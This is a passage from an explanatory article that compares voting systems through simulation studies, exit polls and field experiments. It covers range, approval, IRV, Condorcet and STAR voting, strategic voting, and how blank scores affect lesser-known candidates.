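The simulated voters also have independent opinions and no shared leaning, so as the electorate grows, the candidates' average ratings converge and it matters less who wins. With four candidates and random utilities, plurality with honest voters has a regret of 0.019 per voter among 20 voters and 0.006 among 200. The ratio of plurality's regret to range voting's only rises from 5.7 to 5.8. Smith takes the steady ratio as a sign that the results would hold for millions of voters, and it may well be one. But both regrets shrink as the electorate grows, and their ratio doesn't measure how much the choice of system matters to voters.

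### Adding one person's utility to another's

Calculating Bayesian regret requires utilities in common units. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that people already compare utilities in everyday life, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. Economists who follow Lionel Robbins answer that we see only into our own minds and that such comparisons are meaningless. Harsanyi replies that we can easily get them wrong, especially for people whose culture is far from ours, but that a mistaken comparison still has meaning. Harsanyi concedes that some cases are hard, such as admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art who say it gives them intense pleasure. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends the comparisons and grants that many modern economists reject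 them.

Smith's honest range voters rescale their own opinions and know nothing about anyone else's, as Shentrup pointed out. The critic in the blog discussion was therefore wrong to claim that they use information no real voter has about how their feelings compare with other people's. The objection does apply to the regret calculation, because the program compares utilities across voters each time it identifies the best candidate. The regret figures are therefore meaningful only if such comparisons are.

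*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) partly addresses the practical difficulty. If people's scales differ in unknown ways and they misjudge their own utilities, these differences average out in a large electorate, provided they are random and independent from one voter to the next. In one worked case with 600,000 voters, adding up the faulty numbers finds a winner within 1.1% of the best, as a share of the full utility range, 99% of the time. Under further assumptions the same holds for Borda's system, approval voting and any Condorcet method, so the choice between them would matter little.

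The argument holds only if the strength of voters' feelings is unrelated to which side they are on, so it fails if one side cares more than the other.

### Intense minorities and mild majorities

Smith considers a case that Pivato's assumptions exclude. If 51% of voters think A is better by 1 unit and 49% think B is better by 97, a majority vote elects A. Among 100 voters, A's supporters gain 51 units in total and B's supporters lose 4,753. Smith concludes that majorities can be wrong.

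Terry Bouricius, a longtime advocate of IRV, objected in the blog discussion that "most people will never be willing to abandon the principle of majority rule". Bouricius gave the example of an election in which 55% of voters mildly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B, and predicted that governments would never adopt a system that might elect B.

In a two-way race between A and B, though, range voting would also elect A if voters rescale their scores. Bouricius is objecting in that case to the regret measure, which penalizes range voting and majority voting equally for electing A. His objection applies to range voting itself when a third candidate gives the 55 a reason to score B highly, or when some of them choose not to use the full scale.

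Anyone who thinks a majority is entitled to its choice will want a different measure, such as how often a system elects the Condorcet winner. Smith dismisses that measure as contrived to make Condorcet methods look best. Regret is open to a similar charge, because it adds up utilities much as range voting adds up scores. The perfect system that Smith uses as a baseline is range voting by honest voters with no limits on the scale, so honest range voting was almost bound to do well. The strategic results are more informative, because strategic ballots no longer resemble the voters' utilities.

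Regret also measures only what the winner is worth to the voters. It leaves out foreigners, children and future generations, whom a government may also help or harm. A winner who matches the voters' preferences may still govern badly. Smith's example is Richard Nixon, who won 61% of the vote in 1972 and would have won under essentially any system, but later resigned. Some of Smith's runs allow for voters who misjudge a candidate, and the choice of system matters least in those runs.

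### Does range voting double the benefit of democracy?

The boldest claim that campaigners draw from the simulation is that switching to range voting would improve matters at least as much as the invention of democracy did. *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals*, a page on the campaign's website, bases this claim on treating an undemocratic government as a random winner. In the first setting, moving from a random winner to strategic plurality lowers regret from 1.502 to 0.915, a drop of 0.587, and moving from there to strategic range voting lowers it to 0.316, a further drop of 0.600. Smith (2009) repeated the claim to a conference of economists and political scientists in *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems*, and added an estimate, which he called crude, that each day's delay causes 5,000 deaths.

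The arithmetic is right, and the two gains are also about equal in the second setting and in the ignorance run with 200 voters. But they are equal only when voters are strategic and the frontrunners are preset. If plurality voters are honest, democracy's gain in the first setting is 1.016, and honest range voting adds 0.437, or 43%. If they are strategic but follow an honest poll, plurality's regret is 0.427, the same as in a two-round election, and its gain is 1.075. Even a perfect system could add at most 0.427, or 40%. No voting system could double the benefit in either case.

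The comparison also relies on treating a king or dictator as a random candidate. The campaign defends this on its page by saying that monarchs trained from birth to rule and were probably at least as good as one. If they were better, elections brought a smaller gain and the claim would be stronger. But a ruler who can't lose office may govern worse than the same person would under the threat of defeat, and elections let a country remove a bad government without violence. The simulation has one election and no second term, so it leaves out both effects.

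Shentrup cited evidence that democracies do better on infant mortality, life expectancy and income. Those differences reflect everything that comes with democracy, including courts and a free press, and they can't be multiplied by a ratio from a model of who wins a single election. Another commenter asked for systematic evidence that different electoral rules lead to different policies, and knew of none.

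## What other simulations find

Other simulations support Smith's finding that plurality voting often elects a poor candidate, but they don't reproduce range voting's large lead. Most leave range voting out. In a study of more than 120,000 elections built from German opinion surveys, honest range voting with rescaled scores does about as well as approval voting, Borda's system and Condorcet methods. The studies disagree much more about IRV and the effects of strategic voting.

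### Two ways to score a winner

Merrill's *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984) compared seven systems on two measures, social utility efficiency and Condorcet efficiency. Social utility efficiency is the same measure as Weber's effectiveness, or voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE). In the 100-voter election, Centre scores 100% on this measure, while Left and Right, both worse than a random choice, score −46% and −54%. Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the system elects that candidate.

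The figures below come from Merrill's later book, as reproduced by Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*, a page that promotes a hybrid of IRV and Condorcet voting. Each simulated election has five candidates, and all voters vote honestly. In the first column, voters' opinions are random. In the others, voters' positions on two issues follow a bell curve, and each voter prefers the nearest candidate. The candidates are either as spread out as the voters or only half as spread out. Each cell gives utility efficiency first and Condorcet efficiency second, in per cent.

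| System | Random opinions | Two issues, candidates spread out | Two issues, candidates bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70 / 60 | 64 / 57 | −1 / 21 |
| IRV | 82 / 88 | 88 / 78 | 40 / 34 |
| Approval | 90 / 67 | 96 / 74 | 96 / 73 |
| Borda | 95 / 85 | 98 / 86 | 97 / 84 |
| Condorcet (Black) | 93 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 100 |

Condorcet efficiency and utility efficiency can rank systems differently. With random opinions, IRV elects the Condorcet winner far more often than approval voting does, but approval voting has higher utility efficiency. When approval voting doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, it usually elects someone about as good.

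Bunching hurts plurality and IRV by producing the centre squeeze. Accurate Democracy also reproduces a 1978 simulation by John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen with four bunched candidates and 1,000 voters. A Condorcet method elected the candidate nearest the centre 87% of the time, Borda 81%, IRV 33% and plurality 23%. Plurality elected the candidate farthest from the centre 38% of the time.

Real candidates might avoid these positions. Merrill's results suggest that under plurality, two-round elections and IRV, candidates who want to win would not all move to the middle. If so, the settings in which IRV does worst would be less common in real elections than in simulations that place candidates at random.

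### When the majority's choice is also the best

Condorcet methods do well on utility even though they ignore how strongly voters feel. For any two candidates, A and B, each voter can be given a number for how much better A is than B, which is negative if B is better. A has the higher total utility if the average of these numbers is above zero, and a majority prefers A if their median is above zero. Majority rule and total utility therefore disagree only when the average and the median fall on opposite sides of zero.

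In Smith's example of a mild majority and an intense minority, the median is +1 and the average is −47. In the 100-voter election, the median between Centre and Left is +6 and the average is +2.68, so Centre beats Left on both measures.

Pivato proved that if voters' utilities are drawn independently from a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve, a large electorate almost certainly has a Condorcet winner who also has the highest total utility. With a bell curve, the differences between voters' utilities for two candidates are spread symmetrically, so the average and median differences are the same. Like Pivato's result on faulty utilities, this one fails if one side cares much more than the other.

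Merrill's simulations come close to this result but don't match it. In elections that have a Condorcet winner, that candidate also has the highest utility 78% of the time when opinions are random and 80% to 90% of the time when they are based on issues. However, Black's system has a utility efficiency of at least 93% in every setting, so voters usually lose little when the Condorcet winner isn't the candidate with the highest utility.

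### Elections built from voters' ratings

Researchers can use surveys in which people rate politicians instead of inventing voters' opinions. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The Relative Efficiency of Approval and Condorcet Voting Procedures*, used "feeling thermometer" ratings from American presidential election surveys between 1972 and 1984 as utilities. Winners under approval voting and a Condorcet method had very similar average utility, and winners under honest plurality voting had significantly less.

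Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, compared 54 systems in three-candidate elections from six sources: a German survey, an American survey and four mathematical models. They measured how often each system elects the candidate with the highest total rating if voters are honest. They also measured how often it resists strategy, meaning that no group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else's stay the same. The German survey gave 126,637 elections, one for every trio of politicians rated in each of 610 polls between 1977 and 2008. Its results, in per cent, include the following.

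| System | Elects the best candidate | Resists strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 90.3 | 77.5 |
| IRV | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Condorcet, then IRV if there is no Condorcet winner | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Condorcet (Schulze) | 95.2 | 84.6 |
| Borda | 95.4 | 62.3 |
| Approval | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Range, rescaled ballots | 95.5 | 70.3 |
| Range, survey ratings as given | 100.0 | 18.1 |

Range voting's perfect score in the last row is guaranteed because the survey ratings serve as both ballots and utilities, so the count adds up the same numbers that define the best candidate. Once each voter stretches their ratings to the full scale, range voting leads approval voting by about a tenth of a point. IRV trails by one point and plurality by five.

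These gaps are much smaller than Smith's. On the VSE scale, honest range voting scores 97% in Smith's first setting, approval 86% and IRV 78%. Green-Armytage and colleagues count how often the best candidate wins, while VSE measures how good the winner is. But they also calculated the average utility of the winners and found little difference. The number of candidates probably matters more than the choice of scale. With three candidates, there are fewer ways to elect the wrong one, and many trios of well-known politicians may have had an obvious favourite. The trios also include politicians who would never have run against each other.

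Two 2026 studies tested what happens when voters leave candidates unranked. McCune and Wilson found that partial ballots make both IRV and Condorcet methods more likely to elect the candidate with the lowest total utility, at about the same rate. McCune and colleagues found that realistic ballots narrow Condorcet methods' lead over IRV in electing moderates. With these ballots, Borda's system sometimes elects more moderate winners than Condorcet methods do, as does Bucklin voting, which adds in second choices, then third choices and so on until someone has a majority. Neither study tested approval or range voting.

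Holliday and Pacuit have also revisited Merrill's question about the utility of winners. Holliday's *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) cites their 2024 work for the claim that Condorcet methods elect candidates who are highly representative of the electorate. Holliday advocates one such method, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties by the smallest loss.

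### Which systems are easiest to exploit

In the German elections, the systems differ far more in how open they are to strategy than in their results when voters are honest. Compared with the Condorcet–IRV hybrid, approval voting elects the best candidate in 0.2% more elections but is open to strategy in 26% more. Green-Armytage and colleagues conclude that the hybrid offers the best combination of the two, unless voters are certain to be honest.

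Accurate Democracy adapts an example from Merrill to show why IRV is hard to exploit. Of nine voters, four rank A, B, C, four rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner and also wins under Borda and IRV. Suppose B's supporters falsely rank C above A, a strategy called burying.

- Under Borda's system, B wins with 12 points to A's 9 and C's 6.
- Under a Condorcet method, A still beats B by 5 to 4, but C now beats A by 5 to 4 and B beats C by 8 to 1. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, and the result depends on the fallback rule. With Black's rule, B wins.
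- Under IRV, C has one first place and drops out, and A beats B by 5 to 4. B is still in the final round, so the second choices of B's supporters never count.

The hybrid uses IRV when there is no Condorcet winner, so A wins there too. IRV is still vulnerable to a different strategy, in which voters abandon their favourite for a compromise. Left supporters could elect Centre this way in the 100-voter election. The strategy can also work under the hybrid, but only if some candidate would beat the winner head-to-head on honest ballots, or if voters can create a cycle that IRV resolves in their favour.

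Approval voters can vote strategically without misstating their order of preference. If all nine voters mark their top two, A wins with 9 marks to B's 8. If B's supporters drop A, B wins by 8 to 5. If A's supporters then drop B, A wins by 5 to 4. All the ballots in these three counts are honest in the sense that nobody marks a candidate while leaving out one they prefer. The election would count as open to strategy in the German figures because B's supporters can change the first result, but those figures don't allow for the response by A's supporters.

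Approval and range voting also score low for a more basic reason. Under nearly all of the 54 systems, a majority that agrees on a candidate can elect that candidate if it knows how everyone else is voting. So whenever a majority prefers someone else to the winner, the election is open to strategy. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one never makes such a system easier to exploit. With that rule added, range voting with rescaled ballots resists strategy in 81% of the German elections, up from 70%.

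The study measures whether strategic voting could work, not how often voters would try it. A group may need thousands of voters to act together, and its members may know too little to choose the right ballots. Strategic voting could therefore do little harm in a real election, even under a system that often fails this test.

### Clustered voters and STAR voting

Jameson Quinn, one of Wolk's co-authors on the STAR paper, designed a model to make simulated voters more realistic. According to *What is Voter Satisfaction Efficiency?*, models that use random opinions produce too many near-ties and elections without a Condorcet winner, while those that use bell curves on a few issues produce almost none. In Quinn's model, issues come in groups, such as social or foreign policy. Within each group, voters belong to clusters that hold similar positions and care about the issues to a similar degree.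 A voter may share a cluster with some people on social policy and with others on foreign policy.

Quinn sorted the simulated elections by type. In almost half, the Condorcet winner also has the most first places, and any reasonable system should elect them. In about 9%, the Condorcet winner has the fewest first places of the three strongest candidates, so IRV would probably eliminate them in a centre squeeze. About 2% have no Condorcet winner. Centre squeezes have been far rarer in actual American ranked elections, so Quinn's model contains many more difficult elections than voters have faced so far. It may still describe what would happen if more strong candidates ran.

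Wolk and colleagues used a version of this model with 10,000 electorates, each with six candidates and either 101 or 5,001 voters. The voters either ignored the other voters or responded to a poll that contained random errors. STAR voting and a Condorcet method had the highest VSE. Approval voting did notably well when voters behaved in the way that suited it best. The results were broadly similar with three, nine or twelve candidates and with other models of opinion.

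Wolk campaigns for STAR, so the 2023 paper's choice of systems and strategies deserves attention. According to the paper, Quinn's early models came before serious campaigning for STAR and helped to inspire it, and Quinn had hoped they would favour methods like majority judgment. But the paper does not test plain range voting, although Quinn's 2017 simulations did, so it can't show whether STAR's runoff, the main difference between the two systems, improves on range voting's simple total.

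The paper also measures the incentive to use a given strategy. In each election, it takes a group of voters who could use the strategy and changes their ballots one by one until the winner changes. It then calculates what the voter who tipped the result gains or loses, as a share of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. If the winner never changes, the gain is zero. The incentive is the average gain over all elections.

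| System | Most rewarding strategy | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Abandon the favourite for a stronger candidate | 14% |
| Approval | Put the cut-off between the two most popular candidates | 10% |
| IRV | Rank a stronger candidate above the favourite | 3% |
| STAR | Raise some scores without changing the order | 2% |

Under the Condorcet method, none of the strategies Wolk and colleagues tested helped the voters who used them on average, although in the German data a Condorcet method is open to strategy in about 15% of elections. These findings are compatible because Green-Armytage and colleagues look for any set of ballots that would change the result, while Wolk and colleagues test particular strategies and count the elections in which they backfire.

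Approval voting's 10% also means something different from plurality's 14%, because an approval voter who moves the cut-off can keep supporting their favourite, while a plurality voter has to give theirs up. The 10% matters most to people who want approval ballots to show how much support each candidate has.

### Does strategic voting make the winners worse?

Smith found that strategic voting nearly doubled plurality's regret in the first setting, but other studies found that strategic voting can help. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008), Lehtinen simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters. Each voter saw the candidates' shares of support with random errors, estimated the chance of each tie, and cast the ballot with the highest expected gain. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each combination of assumptions and counted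 how often the candidate with the highest total utility won.

Approval voting did well whether voters were strategic or marked every candidate they rated above their own average. In some runs, voters who ranked X second liked X a lot, while those who ranked Y second liked Y only a little. When this difference was largest and information was least reliable, about 87% of the voters who ranked X second marked X as well as their favourite, compared with 12% for Y and about half for the third candidate, Z. Strategic voters thus gave extra marks mostly to the candidate whom other groups of voters liked best, which pushed the result towards the candidate with the highest total utility.

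Approval voting did slightly worse when voters had better information. In the runs above, voters knew only about other people's first choices. When the signals also reflected how many voters would approve each candidate, Y's supporters could see that Y had no chance. Nearly all of them then marked their second choice, even if they barely preferred that candidate to their last choice. X therefore lost much of the advantage of being better liked, and Z sometimes won. The leader rule has a similar weakness.

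Plurality voting also gained from strategy in Lehtinen's simulations, because supporters of weak candidates switched to broadly acceptable ones. It did almost as well as approval voting when voters had good information about how strongly others felt and refused to switch to a candidate they barely preferred to the one they liked least. Without that information, it did clearly worse. Lehtinen concludes that approval voting depends less on what voters know.

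There are two reasons for caution. First, Lehtinen notes that the simulated elections are closer than most real ones. Second, when voters were extremely confident in their information, the program often calculated a zero chance for every tie. Those voters marked only their favourite, so approval voting gave the same results as honest plurality. Lehtinen considers that much confidence unrealistic and attributes part of the effect to rounding in the program.

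Approval voting does worse in small groups whose members know each other's preferences. In *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, Hayes (1987) looked for stable sets of ballots, in which no voter would want to change their own ballot if the others stayed the same. With honest voters, Borda's system was most efficient, followed by approval voting and then plurality. With strategic voters in small, well-informed electorates, plurality ranked first and approval voting last on one of Hayes's two measures. Hayes also showed that honest ballots come closer to being stable as the electorate grows or voters know less, so the reversal mainly concerns small groups such as committees.

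### Why the rankings differ

The gaps between systems depend on the number of candidates. *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program, reproduces Weber's results for random opinions, in which plurality's efficiency falls as candidates are added and that of Borda's system rises. With 255 candidates, plurality's efficiency is 13% and Borda's is almost 100%. If each voter must mark half of the candidates, efficiency rises from 75% with three candidates to 83% with ten and 86% with 255. The three-candidate figure is well below Weber's for approval voting, because voters who must mark a fixed number cannot choose their own cut-off. Green-Armytage and colleagues' three-candidate elections are therefore an easier test for plurality than the five- or six-candidate elections used by Merrill, Smith and Wolk.

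The way a study generates voters' opinions affects IRV's results the most. In Merrill's settings, IRV's utility efficiency ranges from 40% to 98%, depending on how closely the candidates are bunched, how many issues there are and whether voters' positions on different issues are correlated. Approval voting's stays between 90% and 98%. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that the two surveys, a model with eight issues and one other mathematical model gave similar results, while the random-opinion and single-issue models gave unusual results. With random opinions and many voters, all the candidates get almost the same number of first choices, which is rare in real elections. With one issue, only the two outermost candidates can be anybody's last choice. Smith's first setting uses random opinions, so its figures are a weak guide to elections with clear political camps.

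For approval voting, the assumed cut-off can decide the result. Merrill assumes, as do Green-Armytage and colleagues, that honest voters mark every candidate they rate at or above their own average rating. Wolk and colleagues put the cut-off for voters who ignore polls 40% of the way from the average to the favourite's rating. In the 100-voter election, a Left supporter's average is 5.3, so a voter using the average as the cut-off also marks Centre, whom they rate 6. The stricter cut-off is 7.2, so the same voter marks only Left. With the average as the cut-off, Centre wins with 100 marks and approval voting scores 100%. With the stricter cut-off, everyone marks only their favourite, Left wins, and the score is −46%.

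Quinn's 2017 simulations tested an electorate in which 60% of voters mark only their favourite and 40% mark every candidate they rate above their average. In the 100-voter election, if this split holds in every camp, Centre gets 55 marks and still wins. So approval voting can do well even if most voters mark only their favourite, provided enough of the others support a compromise candidate.

Finally, the studies differ in how they choose the frontrunners for strategic voters. Smith's program in effect picks them at random, while Lehtinen's voters and those of Wolk and colleagues respond to noisy information about actual support. Wolk and colleagues found that using polls to vote strategically raised VSE under every system where it benefited the voters who did it, including plurality and approval voting. In the 100-voter election, a Left supporter who thinks Left and Right are equally likely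 to win expects a utility of 5. The paper's rule is to mark every candidate above that figure, so the voter marks Centre, even if the strict honest cut-off would have excluded Centre. Polls can therefore improve the winners under approval voting, but only if the candidates who look strong in the polls are ones that many voters really support or fear.

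## How lesser-known candidates and small parties fare

Most of these simulations give every voter an opinion of every candidate, but real voters often know nothing about some of the candidates on their ballot. *Blanks (Xs)*, a page on the range voting campaign's website, cites a 1958 survey of US congressional districts where a Democrat faced a Republican. Only 24% of constituents had read or heard anything about both candidates, and 46% had read or heard nothing about either.

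The campaign argues that range voting gives lesser-known candidates a better chance than approval voting does. A better chance could mean that an unknown candidate can win, that only the voters who know a candidate decide that candidate's rating, or that a losing candidate can show enough support to help a small party grow. The first two depend mainly on how the count treats blank ratings, and the third on how people score candidates they expect to lose.

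### What a blank counts for

Under approval voting, a candidate left unmarked because the voter doesn't know them counts the same as one the voter rejects. California's 2003 recall election had 135 candidates, and *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* uses the example of voters who know something about five of them. If such a voter approves two, the 130 unknown candidates count the same as the three the voter rejected. IRV has a similar effect, because a ballot never passes to a candidate the voter left unranked.

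Range voting can either count a blank as 0 or ignore it. Suppose 1,000 voters all score a well-known candidate, who averages 6 out of 10. Ten fans give an unknown candidate 9, and everyone else leaves that candidate blank. If the highest total wins, the well-known candidate wins by 6,000 to 90. If the highest average wins, the unknown candidate wins by 9 to 6, although 990 voters gave that candidate no score.

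*Blanks (Xs)* defends the average by arguing that 0 is a strong opinion and that voters who know nothing about a candidate should be able to leave the decision to others. It compares the count to estimating the total of 5,000 dice when 4,000 have rolled under the couch. The 1,000 visible dice are a better guide to the rest than assuming that every hidden die shows zero. But this works only if the voters who score a candidate are a fair sample. The people who know an obscure candidate are often friends or party members, who probably like the candidate more than other voters would.

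According to the STAR Voting campaign's website, averaging scores would give little-known candidates with a few strong supporters an unfair advantage, so STAR counts blanks as zeros. The Fedora Project, which develops a free operating system, also counted blanks as zeros in a range voting election, according to *"No opinion" option not available in voting tool*, a ticket on its website.

Counting blanks as 0 protects well-known candidates only if 0 is the lowest score. In *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, Baujard and Igersheim (2010) give this as part of their reason for rejecting a scale of −1, 0 and 1 for their 2007 experiment in France. Suppose 400 of 1,000 voters give a well-known candidate 1, 450 give −1 and 150 give 0. The total is −50, so a candidate whom everyone leaves blank wins with 0. On the scale of 0, 1 and 2 that they used instead, the same votes give the well-known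 candidate 950 and the blank candidate 0. They observed that voters very often left one minor candidate, Schivardi, ungraded.

### Zeros instead of blanks

Even if the highest average wins, a few hostile voters can stop an unknown candidate. For example, an unknown candidate scored by only 10 of 1,000 voters might average 9. If six of the other 990 voters write 0 instead of leaving a blank, that average falls to 5.6, and the known candidate wins.

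Many voters do write 0. *What if the 2004 US presidential election had been held using Range* (Smith, Quintal and Greene, 2005) prints the range ballots from an exit poll on Long Island, New York. One of the pollsters allowed blanks, and 63 of that pollster's voters scored at least one of the seven candidates. They wrote 193 zeros and left 77 blanks. Some of the zeros went to George W. Bush or John Kerry, whom every voter knew, but zeros also outnumbered blanks for the Libertarian candidate, Michael Badnarik. Of the 63 voters, 32 gave him 0, 18 left him blank and 13 gave him a higher score.

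Instructions can change this habit. In a University of Iowa poll in 2000, respondents were told that 50 was neutral, and 50 was the most common score, according to the campaign's notes on the data, *Range voting poll was done in 2000 by Univ. of Iowa*.

Voters can't give 0 to someone whose name isn't on the ballot. Where elections allow write-in candidates, anyone who wrote in their own name with the top score would win on a plain average, unless another candidate also had a perfect average. Range voting campaigners therefore recommend a quorum, a minimum level of support that a candidate needs to win.

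### Quorum rules

The table shows how many fans the unknown candidate would need under different rules if each fan gives the candidate a 9 and everyone else leaves that score blank.

| Rule | Fans needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Highest average, no quorum | 1 |
| Highest average after adding 100 ballots that give everyone 0 | 154 |
| Highest average, with scores from at least a quarter as many voters as the most-scored candidate | 250 |
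| Highest average, with at least half of the highest total | 334 |
| Highest average, with scores from at least half of the voters | 500 |
| Highest total | 667 |

The campaign first required a winning candidate to have scores from at least half of the voters. *Why the 'half' cutoff in rule d?* explains why the campaign dropped that rule. Suppose 26% of voters support A, 26% support B and 48% support C. If the supporters of A and B all leave C blank, only 48% of voters have scored C, so C cannot win under that rule.

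The campaign lowered the requirement to a quarter of the number of scores that the most-scored candidate received, but this left a loophole for write-in candidates. If 26% of voters wrote in a name and gave it the top score, the other voters wouldn't think to give that person 0. The campaign now requires a candidate to have at least half of the highest total, which at least one candidate always has.

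In *Eric Sanders proposes a new quorum system* (2015), an online discussion that Clay Shentrup started, Andy Jennings compared six ways of dealing with blanks and pointed out that a fixed quorum can make a vote backfire. Suppose a candidate needs 500 scores to qualify, and a rival to the known candidate averages 9 from 499 voters. One more voter gives the known candidate 10 and the rival 0. The rival now qualifies, and wins with an average of 8.98. Under the half-of-the-total rule this can't happen, because a 0 adds nothing to the rival's total.

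Adding zero ballots avoids a sudden threshold, but someone has to choose how many to add. If the unknown candidate has 154 fans, adding 100 zero ballots elects that candidate, while adding 110 elects the known one. Jennings preferred the plain total because it is the only one of the six under which an extra ballot that scores A above B can never change the winner from A to B. Smith thought the plain average would work well in large elections because enough people give unknown candidates 0.

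In practice, neither system is likely to elect someone almost nobody knows. The rules differ most for a candidate whom a third or a half of voters know and like. In the example, a candidate with 400 fans would win under the campaign's present rule but lose if the highest total won.

### The nursery effect

Smith's main argument about small parties rests on the point that voters gain almost nothing by exaggerating a hopeless candidate's score. The chance that this score changes the winner can easily be below 10^−100, according to *Range Voting, aka Score Voting*, so even slight satisfaction from being honest is worth more. Under range voting, a voter might therefore give 0s and 99s to the candidates who could win, but an honest 23 to a small party's candidate. Smith expects most such voters to leave that candidate unmarked under approval voting.

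Smith calls this the "nursery effect" because range voting would shelter small parties while they are weak. *The "Nursery Effect"* predicts that honest scores could lift a small party to 10% or 20%, which would attract donors, supporters and better candidates. Once the party looked able to win, voters would start to exaggerate their scores for it, and its results under range and approval voting would become similar. Smith also thinks small parties will unite behind range voting but not approval voting, and fears that approval voting could even keep two parties in permanent control.

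### The 2004 exit poll

Smith's evidence comes from two polls on the day of the 2004 US presidential election. On Long Island, Smith and Douglas Greene asked people who had just voted to score seven presidential candidates from 0 to 100. They collected 122 ballots, including their own two. In and around Philadelphia, Jacqueline Quintal, a student at New York University, questioned 656 voters about approval voting. The table gives the main results in per cent. Range results are average scores, ignoring blanks.

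| Candidate | National vote | Approval, Philadelphia area | Range, blanks allowed | Range, no blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 50.7 | 39.1 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Kerry | 48.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| Ralph Nader (independent) | 0.4 | 20.7 | 30.3 | 17.4 |
| Badnarik (Libertarian) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| David Cobb (Green) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Michael Peroutka (Constitution) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.8 |

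The campaign summarizes Badnarik's results as 0.3% under plurality, 0.6% under approval and 9% under range voting. The first figure is a share of votes, the second is the share of voters who approved of Badnarik, and the third is an average score. A fairer comparison is Badnarik's share of the total given to all candidates, which was 0.3% of the votes, 0.5% of the approvals and 5% of the range points. That share is still about ten times as large under range voting as under approval voting.

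But the approval figure represents only four people. Quintal asked voters whom they had voted for, whether they would have voted for Nader, who wasn't on the Pennsylvania ballot, and whether they would have voted for both. They then had to write the names of any other candidates they found acceptable, instead of marking them on a list. Smith and colleagues accept that this takes more effort, but doubt that it explains such a large gap.

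The range ballots suggest that the questionnaire may matter more than they think. Of the 99 voters who scored Badnarik, 30 gave him more than 0, and nine gave him 50 or more, where 50 meant "middling". If those nine alone had approved him, his approval would have been 9%. So either most of them would have withheld their approval, as the nursery effect predicts, or Quintal's questions missed much of Badnarik's support. The poll can't show which explanation is right.

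Nader shows no clear nursery effect, since his 21% approval lies between the two range results. Greene made voters score everyone and encouraged them to give 0 to candidates they didn't know, while Smith let voters do as they liked. The authors call this difference an amateurish mistake. It probably explains much of the gap between the two range results, though Greene's area may also have had fewer Nader supporters.

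Other factors could have inflated the range scores. The ballot included a paragraph that promoted range voting and said it might weaken two-party dominance. The voters who agreed to stop may have been more curious than most. They had about a minute to decide and knew their answers would affect nothing. People also overstate their support for small parties to pollsters. In Quintal's poll, 4.7% said they would have voted for Nader, about nine times Nader's share in the states where he was on the ballot.

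Only about a quarter of the range ballots were all-or-nothing, and voters who gave points to anyone besides Bush and Kerry were less likely to use both ends of the scale. This fits Smith's view that small parties attract honest voters. But even after the pitch, only 45 of the 122 thought range voting was better than plurality voting, and 70 thought it was worse. Quintal's respondents also opposed approval voting, by 296 to 238, and 122 had no clear view.

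### Whether support for losers matters

The nursery effect depends on scores for hopeless candidates not changing who wins, since that is why voters are supposed to score them honestly. Smith and colleagues mention the objection that these scores don't affect the result, and reply that they still matter, though less than the others. But if the scores don't change who wins, any benefit must come later, through donations, publicity and stronger candidates. A one-day poll can't show whether this would happen.

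Under range voting, a small party could also lose support just as it becomes a contender. Suppose 10 of 100 voters give a party 99, 60 give it 20 and 30 give it 0, for an average of about 22. If the party then looks able to win and the 60 mild supporters give it 0 to protect a bigger party, its average falls to about 10. The party keeps growing only if enough of its mild supporters come to prefer it to the leading candidates.

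The campaign also argues that IRV does little for small parties. In Australia's 2004 lower house election, which used IRV, the strongest third party got about 7% of first preferences, and all third parties together got 13%. Under plurality voting, third-party candidates for US president together got just under 4% in 2000 but about 19% in 1992. These figures are weak evidence about the voting systems, because the parties and issues were different. First-preference shares will also usually be smaller than approval rates or average scores, because each voter has only one first preference.

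Most small-party voters also have a preference between the major-party candidates. FairVote's *Most 2024 third-party voters support ranked choice voting* reports a poll that asked these voters what they would have done if only the two major-party candidates had stood. Of those polled, 55% would have voted for Donald Trump and 27% for Kamala Harris, while 13% would not have voted for president. Under approval voting, range voting or IRV, the 82% with a preference could have supported both a small-party candidate and a major-party one on the same ballot.

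### Who gained in the French experiments

Researchers in France have run larger experiments, inviting people who had just voted in a presidential election to vote again under other systems. The official first round uses plurality voting.

In France's 2002 presidential election, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the run-off against President Jacques Chirac. Several thousand voters took part in an approval voting experiment that year. *The 2002 French Approval Voting study* reproduces the results, in which Chirac came first with 36.7% approval and Le Pen fourth with 25.1%. A run-off between the two most-approved candidates would therefore have excluded Le Pen.

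In *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014) report on the 2012 election, when 2,340 people at five polling stations in three places each cast an approval ballot and a range ballot. The range scores ran from 0 to 2, −1 to 1 or 0 to 20, depending on the place. Of the volunteers who revealed their official vote, 41% had chosen the Socialist François Hollande, compared with 33% of all voters at the same polling stations and 29% nationally. To correct for this, the researchers used only the 1,294 ballots with a usable answer and weighted them to match the national result.

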